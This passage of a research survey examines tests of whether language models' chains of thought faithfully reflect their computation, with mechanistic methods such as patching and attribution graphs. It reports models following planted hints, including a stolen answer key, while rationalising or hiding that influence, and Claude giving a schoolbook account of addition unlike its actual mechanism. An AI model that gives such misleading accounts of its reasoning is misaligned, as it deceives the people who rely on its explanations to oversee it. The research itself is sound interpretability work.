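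Lanham and colleagues also tested two explanations of why chains help. The first is that extra tokens give the model more forward passes, whatever the words are. Replacing the chains with rows of dots did not raise accuracy. The second is that the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. When a language model reworded the opening sentences of the chains without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task.

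A chain of thought can be faithful even if removing it doesn't change the model's answer. A person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 can still write out a correct account of why. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled may be faithful, and that reasoning may change the answer without being faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adds evidence that being unfaithful is different from having no effect on the answer. Chains left the answer unchanged mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, whereas unfaithful chains were more common where its beliefs were weak.

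The best-known result of Lanham and colleagues' 2023 study is that larger models reason less faithfully. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-weight model changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-weight model did. On addition problems, larger models also relied less on their chains, and all models relied on them less when the sums were easier. These results could simply mean that capable models often don't need the chain. Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to find out how the models actually reasoned, and they say that without one it is unclear how much to rely on each test.

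### Removing a step from the weights

A model can still use a fact it learned in training, such as "air conducts heat poorly", after the sentence stating it is deleted from the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model's weights instead of the text.

Their method starts by having the model write a chain and answer the question. They split the chain into sentences, take a fresh copy of the model for each sentence, and train that copy to make the sentence less likely. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), which reuses the method, gives the quantity that this training minimises:

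$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the altered copy's probability for the sentence divided by the original model's, both given the same preceding text, and $\beta$ is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the copy's probability falls. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on sentences from other chains, so that the copy keeps its general ability to write.

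The researchers then ask the altered copy the original question and make it answer without a chain. Suppose the question is whether soup stays warm longest in a steel, copper or foam cup, and the original model answered foam and wrote that air conducts heat poorly. If the copy that has unlearned this sentence answers steel, the sentence counts as faithful. A whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues also score each sentence by how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer.

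The test covered four small open models and four sets of questions. It rated between 22% and 71% of chains faithful, depending on the model and dataset. Both extremes came from StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. An added-mistakes test on the same models and questions rated fewer chains faithful in 12 of the 16 combinations. When unlearning succeeded, the altered copy's new chain usually supported a different answer too, which suggests that the training did more than suppress one sentence.

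Tutek and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because a model may have several routes to an answer, so removing one true reason may not change it, and because the unlearning sometimes fails. The bound holds only if each changed answer comes from losing the information in the sentence. To check this, they tested the altered copies on 20 other questions from the same dataset. The copies gave the same answers as before about 95% of the time or more, and their scores on a general knowledge exam barely changed.

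Mitsuhashi and colleagues objected in 2026 that unlearning irrelevant text also changes the score. The checks on other questions would not rule this out, because training on a sentence that follows a particular question could disturb the model's answer to that question without affecting the others. Tutek and colleagues found that stronger unlearning went with more changed answers (a correlation of 0.935) and took this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful, but such disturbance would produce the same pattern. A better comparison would be to unlearn an unrelated sentence equally strongly, ask the same question, and count only the difference in effect.

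The test also covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, so a high score means that the chain states information the model uses, not that the model needed to write it down.

### Planting a hint

Editing and unlearning cannot reveal a cause that the chain never mentions, so researchers also put a known influence into the prompt and look for it in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains justified the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the position.

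Later tests mostly use explicit hints. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues (2025) added six types of hint to questions from two exam-style benchmarks and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

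Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, some released as recently as early 2026. Each model first answered 498 questions without hints, then answered each question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, one claimed that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and one presented the answer as if it came from a stolen answer key. The others moved the option to position A, placed the answer in the question's metadata, or described what an automatic grader expected. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts.

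The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests three possible explanations for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the new judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

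Young's data show how much the judging matters. The main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
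|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every chain of thought that followed the professor's opinion seems to have mentioned the professor, but only about half gave that opinion as a reason for the answer. A model can mention a hint, claim to have solved the problem independently, and then choose the hinted option. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the researcher wants to know, and the choice of definition changes the result by more than 40 points.

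A keyword search also found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users see. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in its final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, but a short final answer may omit the hint because it omits nearly all of the reasoning. Either way, a hint test that uses the full reasoning text shows little about what users of a closed model can learn from its answers.

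### Asking the question both ways

Hints are artificial, and a model might handle the influences in ordinary prompts differently. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models without hints by asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model should say yes to one and no to the other. If it repeatedly says no to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time, something other than those arguments is probably affecting its answers.

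Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly said no in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, a standard it had not applied to the first question.

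The full study used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type, such as those about which book is shorter, had to lean at least 5% towards yes or no. And the version it got wrong more often had to have a correct answer that went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random errors, although only 76% of the flagged pairs, on average, remained flagged when the researchers collected more responses from eight of the models with low rates of unfaithful pairs.

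GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%. DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before responding) had a rate of 0.04%, or two pairs. Raising Claude's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased its rate slightly, because it invented facts to support a yes or a no on some questions it had declined to answer at the lower limit.

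These figures are not directly comparable with the much worse hint results for the same two models, because the rates have different denominators. Hint tests count only cases where an influence changed the answer, whereas the paired-question study counts every pair, including those where the model knows the facts. A model with no bias towards yes or no would score zero, because it would have no bias to leave out of its reasoning. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have very few unexplained biases on geography and film dates and still fail to mention most of the hints that change its answers.

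Arcuschin and colleagues are cautious about why a model's answers change when a question is reordered. The new order might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead to a different answer without any unfaithful reasoning. However, they found that activations recorded before the reasoning began already carried some information about the bias. They also found cases where a model kept its facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other. They treat consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

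### What silence about a hint shows

Barez and colleagues (2025) concluded from such results that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They wanted researchers to keep using chains of thought to communicate, but to stop treating them as explanations without further checks. In a revised version under the same title, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

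Their case depends on three requirements for a faithful chain: changing a step should affect the answer, the answer should come from the stated reasoning, and the chain should include every critical cause. A chain that omits a decisive hint fails the last requirement even if everything in it is true. The 2025 version also required the reasoning to be sound, so an accurate report of a bad argument would not have counted as faithful. The revision still lists soundness but no longer treats it as a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly.

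Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought that omits a hint may only be incomplete. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts, and any readable account of it must leave things out. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint did not mention it. They then looked for evidence that these chains still reflected the models' reasoning.

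They first applied other tests to the silent chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. For that model, unlearning a step changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. Many silent chains therefore contained something that affected the answer, though the unlearning results are open to the objection about irrelevant text.

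They also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. For each question they sampled 128 responses and kept the $n$ that followed the hint, of which $c$ mentioned it. The score they call faithful@k is the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ such responses mentions it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose when the hint was in the metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the explanations that didn't mention the professor were merely incomplete, and argue that a steady rise would not occur if models were only occasionally faithful.

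That argument doesn't work, because the score rises with $k$ whenever some responses mention the hint. If each response had an independent 13% chance of doing so, the score at $k = 16$ would be 0.89, but a user who read one response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. A chance close to zero would equally explain the flat results for the other hints. The model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint also had a precision of only 36%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong, and these errors may account for some of the rise.

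Their strongest evidence separates the two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain written in response. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

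In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 given the original question and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Using the original question with the chain written after seeing the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The hint therefore affects the answer more through the chain than directly, even though the chain never mentions the hint.

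Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models with the professor hint, sometimes larger than the direct effect. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. So chains that don't mention the hint often still affect the answer. But we would also expect a persuasive rationalisation to produce an indirect effect. If a professor's opinion leads a model to invent an argument for option C, and that argument makes option C more likely, the chain is a cause of the answer but still misleads the reader about where the answer came from.

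One of Barez and colleagues' own examples has this form. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote a derivation that ended in 4. The 2025 version states that the intermediate steps had little effect on the answer. The revision drops that claim and describes the model working backwards from 4 to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. On that account, the written step may well have helped produce the answer, but the hint determined the step.

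The disagreement is partly about words. The revised paper classes chains that omit a mental shortcut as "lossy, not false", which is close to Zaman and Srivastava's position. It classes chains that rationalise a hint as actively misleading, and its brief reply to Zaman and Srivastava is that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a danger. They are right that a hint test measures disclosure of one known influence, so if a model acknowledges the hint in 25% of chains, it does not follow that the other 75% are false throughout. But when a hint has reversed the answer, it is hard to see the hint as a detail that a summary could reasonably omit. The hospital in the earlier example would want to know that gender decided the choice between two nurses, even if every reason the model wrote also had some effect.

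### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Each of these tests checks for particular influences, so none of them measures how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. Models can answer some questions without any written reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% on easy science questions this way. Anthropic's researchers have examined the activations of more recent models directly. According to a summary of their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

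If that is right, even a model that wrote down everything it could report would leave out most of its computation. Much of what it left out might be routine work, such as keeping track of grammar, that few readers would want explained. The share of its computation that a model leaves out is therefore a poor guide to how many of its reasons it leaves out.

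## The case for reading the mechanism

Behavioural tests compare an explanation with what a model does, but faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it, concerns how the model does it. Some researchers therefore argue that an explanation should be compared with the model's computation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe neural networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which researchers can observe and change any value. In their view, the hard part is finding the few causal regularities that matter among millions of numbers.

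Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), who hold this view, object in *NeuroFaith* that tests based on edited prompts treat the model as a black box and so depart from the usual definition of faithfulness. However, some ways of looking inside a network give much weaker evidence than others.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a model tracks who is speaking in a dialogue, for example, they would record its activations on thousands of dialogues and train the probe to name the speaker from the activations alone. If the probe works on new dialogues, the activations contain that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what models' activations contain. They caution that researchers still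 need to think carefully about what the presence of information shows.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. In a real model, a probe could probably read an applicant's gender from the activations just after the model had read "a 26-year-old woman", even if the model ignored gender when choosing a nurse.

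Descriptions of single neurons have the same weakness. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of GPT-2 XL, which found that a neuron's activation can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on predictions involving it.

### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses a part of its computation, researchers have to change that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the standard technique, activation patching, with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run this prompt and save the output of one part of the network, such as an attention head. They then run "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part matters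 for recalling where landmarks are.

Patching can miss a part that matters, because other parts that are normally inactive may take over when it changes. Even a successful patch doesn't show what the part contributes. Patching the head would turn "Rome" into "Paris" whether the head passes on the city itself or the identity of the landmark, which later layers then use to look up the city.

### Scoring a circuit

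A circuit is a claim about a whole set of parts. The most studied one, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023, concerns how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". In their account, some attention heads detect which name appears twice and signal heads in later layers not to attend to it. Those later heads then copy the other name, Mary, to the end of the sentence.

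To test a circuit, researchers usually leave it alone and ablate everything else, which means overwriting the other activations to remove their information about the sentence. They then check how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the score for this circuit as

$$\text{recovered} = 100 \times \frac{F(x)_{\text{Mary}} - F(x)_{\text{John}}}{M(x)_{\text{Mary}} - M(x)_{\text{John}}}$$

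Here $M(x)$ is the full model's score for a name before the model converts scores to probabilities, and $F(x)$ is the score after the ablation. In Makelov and colleagues' tests, the full model scored the right name about 3.5 higher than the wrong one on average, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable. If the circuit alone produced a gap of 2.8, it would score 80%.

Miller and colleagues found that this score depends heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network, whether to cut its parts or the connections between them, which values to insert, and at which words. They also choose whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.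 Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

These choices can change the task. If researchers replace each activation outside the circuit with its average over many sentences of the same form, the average keeps whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then only has to pick the right name. If they insert zeros instead, they delete the shared information, and the circuit also has to determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit's score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

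A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which ablation produced it, and scores from studies that used different ablations are not comparable. Tests on networks whose circuits are known could help show which ablations to trust. Even then, the score measures only whether part of the network can reproduce the output of the whole, and several different circuits might do that equally well.

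### Checking an algorithm step by step

Geiger and colleagues' method tests a more specific claim, that the network follows a particular algorithm. The researchers write the algorithm down, guess where the network stores each intermediate result, and check whether changing the stored value has the same effect as it would in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $a = x + y$, stores $a$ at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The test has three steps:

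1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but replace $a$ with its value for (4, 5, 6), which is 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
2. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save its activations at $L$. Then run it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activations at $L$.
3. Compare the results. If the network also gives 12, it behaved as if $L$ held $x + y$.

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The inputs are theirs and happen to show why one trial isn't enough. Each digit in the second input is three larger than its counterpart in the first, so the network would give 12 whichever two digits it added first. The hypotheses make different predictions if the second input is (4, 0, 9) instead.

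| What $L$ holds | Result with (4, 5, 6) | Result with (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| $y + z$ | 11 + 1 = 12 | 9 + 1 = 10 |
| $x + z$ | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. In slightly simplified notation, the definition in Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, is

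$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{a \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the first input, $b$, with the activations at $L$ taken from the second input, $s$. $A_{a \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output with $a$ replaced in the same way. The term in brackets counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

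Reading the mechanism can reveal a difference that doesn't show in the outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs to a true-or-false problem. The algorithm proposed to explain it has two intermediate results, each of which allows 16 interchange interventions. The network matched the algorithm on 26 of the 32, an accuracy of 81.25%.

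Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a harder task, identifying the logical relation between two sentences with many words like "every", "not" and "some". BERT, an early language model, got 88% right after training on the task, and a simpler network got 46%. BERT's internal structure partly matched the logic that had generated the correct answers, but the simpler network's did not.

The location $L$ is rarely a neat group of neurons, because networks tend to spread information across many of them. Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore learns which combination of activations to swap. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers change only the component along it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the same search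 and concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, all in one forward pass, although counting around a twelve-month circle would give the same answer.

Most networks don't match a simple algorithm this well. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers perfectly and tested several algorithms at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, every algorithm with a real intermediate step fit only partly. Among the algorithms that added two numbers first, the one that started with $x + y$ fit best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and hasn't reached $z$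 when it processes $y$.

The hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once and outputs the result scored 100% at every layer, but that description fits anything that adds correctly. A high score therefore means little unless the algorithm has steps that could have turned out wrong. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using different algorithms for different inputs, and they found a trade-off between how many inputs an explanation covers and how accurate it is. Researchers also have to think of the algorithms themselves, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that they have proposed a few candidates by hand from a vast space of possibilities.

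### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that a swap can produce the predicted output by a route that the network never normally uses. They show this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input, $x$, to its output. The units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always 0.

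Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, so that its units hold (1, 0, 1), and swaps in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit is 4 higher in the run on 5, and the swap divides that difference equally between the first two units, adding 2 to each. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of a run on 5, even though the swap didn't change the third unit, the only one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" because the researcher seems to have found where the network stores $x$.

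The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the position of the repeated name. They then swapped activations between sentences with the names in opposite orders, to make the model choose the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Fall in the gap between the names | Answers changed |
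|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later layers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Swapping one direction within the feed-forward block closed nearly half the gap, even though swapping the whole block didn't help at all. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that, like the first unit in the small network, cannot influence the block's output. The direction in the running total passed the same check, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine success. They want more evidence than a successful swap, though they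 don't reject the search itself.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed the search method, reply that such results are discoveries about how a network represents information, and reject the word "illusion". They also point out that the direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and note that the gap between names can halve without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the gap as a measure by arguing that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with effects this large could together change the answer.

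As Wu and colleagues suggest, measuring interchange intervention accuracy would have exposed the misleading direction in GPT-2. It would not have exposed the one in the three-unit network, where swapping along that direction always gives the predicted output and so scores 100%.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that Makelov and colleagues' check is unreliable because it rejects even the third unit, which carries the signal. They remove the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output, swap along what remains, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to a length of one, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. (They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it disappears.) With rescaling, the misleading direction passes too, because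 a network with one output leaves the same remainder for both directions. So the check can't tell the two directions apart in the three-unit network, with or without rescaling, although it did in GPT-2.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small example are artificial, since a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction carry the signal. In GPT-2, the same change would mix activations from separate parts of the network, which is harder to justify. They also find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts would contain two hidden signals that cancel out. That seems a good reason to treat a successful swap as evidence that a direction can control the output, and to ask for further evidence that it normally does.

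### How attribution graphs are built

Interchange interventions test an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to suggest mechanisms, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs.

They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, far outnumber the original neurons, but only a few are active at once, which makes them easier to label. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

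For the prompt they want to study, the researchers copy the original model's attention weights into the version with the substitute. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. This combination is called the local replacement model, and on that prompt it gives exactly the same output as the original. Its features affect one another in a simple way:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

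Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$, and $A_{s \to t}$ is its contribution to $t$. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. A program then removes the features that matter least for the answer, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers label the rest and group similar ones by hand.

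The graph is a set of hypotheses about the original model, and researchers test them by intervening in that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a test in which Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that Claude first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

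### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The two papers also trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main kinds of path running in parallel.

The model adds 36 and 59 using two kinds of pathway. One estimates the size of the answer: features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 must be 95.

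The researchers could label these features with unusual confidence because they recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had made numerous mistakes earlier, when they labelled the same features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they thought the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5.

Suppressing features for the last digit disrupted that path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and suppressing features for size did the opposite. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

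The lookup-table feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Claude had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

They then asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. This is the method taught in school, but nothing like it appeared in the graph, even when the researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating people's written explanations of their own methods in its training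 data.

This example shows what behavioural tests can miss. The explanation is plausible, and an observer who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answer to every two-digit sum that Claude gets right. A test on harder sums might reveal the difference, but the tester would need some idea of where the methods diverge. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) shows how knowing the mechanism can help. It found that the models it tested look only one digit ahead for a carry. For 147 + 255, a model using that rule would start its answer with 3, because 4 + 5 is 9 and doesn't produce a carry by itself, whereas the schoolbook method gives 402.

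Other research also supports the view that language models don't add by the schoolbook method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Ameisen and colleagues consider this account complementary to their own, but the two describe the mechanism in different terms. So the evidence that Claude's explanation was wrong is stronger than the evidence that any one description of its method is complete.

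### How well the graph matches the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original might reach the same output in another way. Their agreement on the prompt is no evidence about this, because the corrections guarantee it. Without the corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model matched the model's most likely next token only 50% of the time. (The test left out tokens that the model got wrong or found very easy.)

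Interventions give better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the original and replacement models had changed in similar ways, but the differences grew over later layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

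The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it left out the interesting part, which was how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. The addition case shows that a model's account of its own method can be wrong, but not how often that happens.

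### NeuroFaith

To measure how often, researchers need a method that can check many explanations automatically. NeuroFaith, the method of Bhan and colleagues, does this in three steps. A second language model lists the concepts that an explanation cites. A technique that they call the interpreter then examines part of the network to decide whether each concept mattered there. The score is the share of the $p$ cited concepts that did:

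$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbb{1}\big[I(c_i) > 0\big]$$

where $I(c_i)$ is the interpreter's result for concept $c_i$.

Bhan and colleagues use two kinds of interpreter. The first checks whether a concept named in the model's explanation also appears in its activations. For example, one question is which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. To reach the answer, Sweden, the model has to identify the director as Ingmar Bergman. If the explanation names Bergman, the interpreter checks whether his name also appears when a language model describes the relevant activations in words. In another case, the model answered correctly and named Morris Halle in its explanation, but the interpreter found Noam Chomsky in the activations, so the explanation counted as unfaithful.

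The second kind is for classification tasks, such as sorting news articles or legal clauses. It gradually erases a concept from the activations and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. (Read literally, the formulas in the paper count a concept as important when erasing it makes the answer more likely, which is presumably a slip of sign.)

They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral. These are the average scores for explanations of correct answers:

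| Model | Two-step questions | News articles | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger Gemma models scored higher on the two-step questions but not on the other tasks. The 27B model ranked first on those questions and last on legal clauses. Explanations of correct answers usually scored higher than explanations of wrong ones. The models answered only 7% to 22% of the two-step questions correctly, so the scores in that column come from a minority of the questions.

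The scores depend on the interpreter. When the models answered a two-step question correctly, the interpreter found the correct intermediate answer in their activations only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes went straight from *Persona* to Sweden without identifying Bergman. But the interpreter could also have failed to read a name that was there. If an explanation named Bergman, NeuroFaith would mark it unfaithful in both cases, although in the second it might be true.

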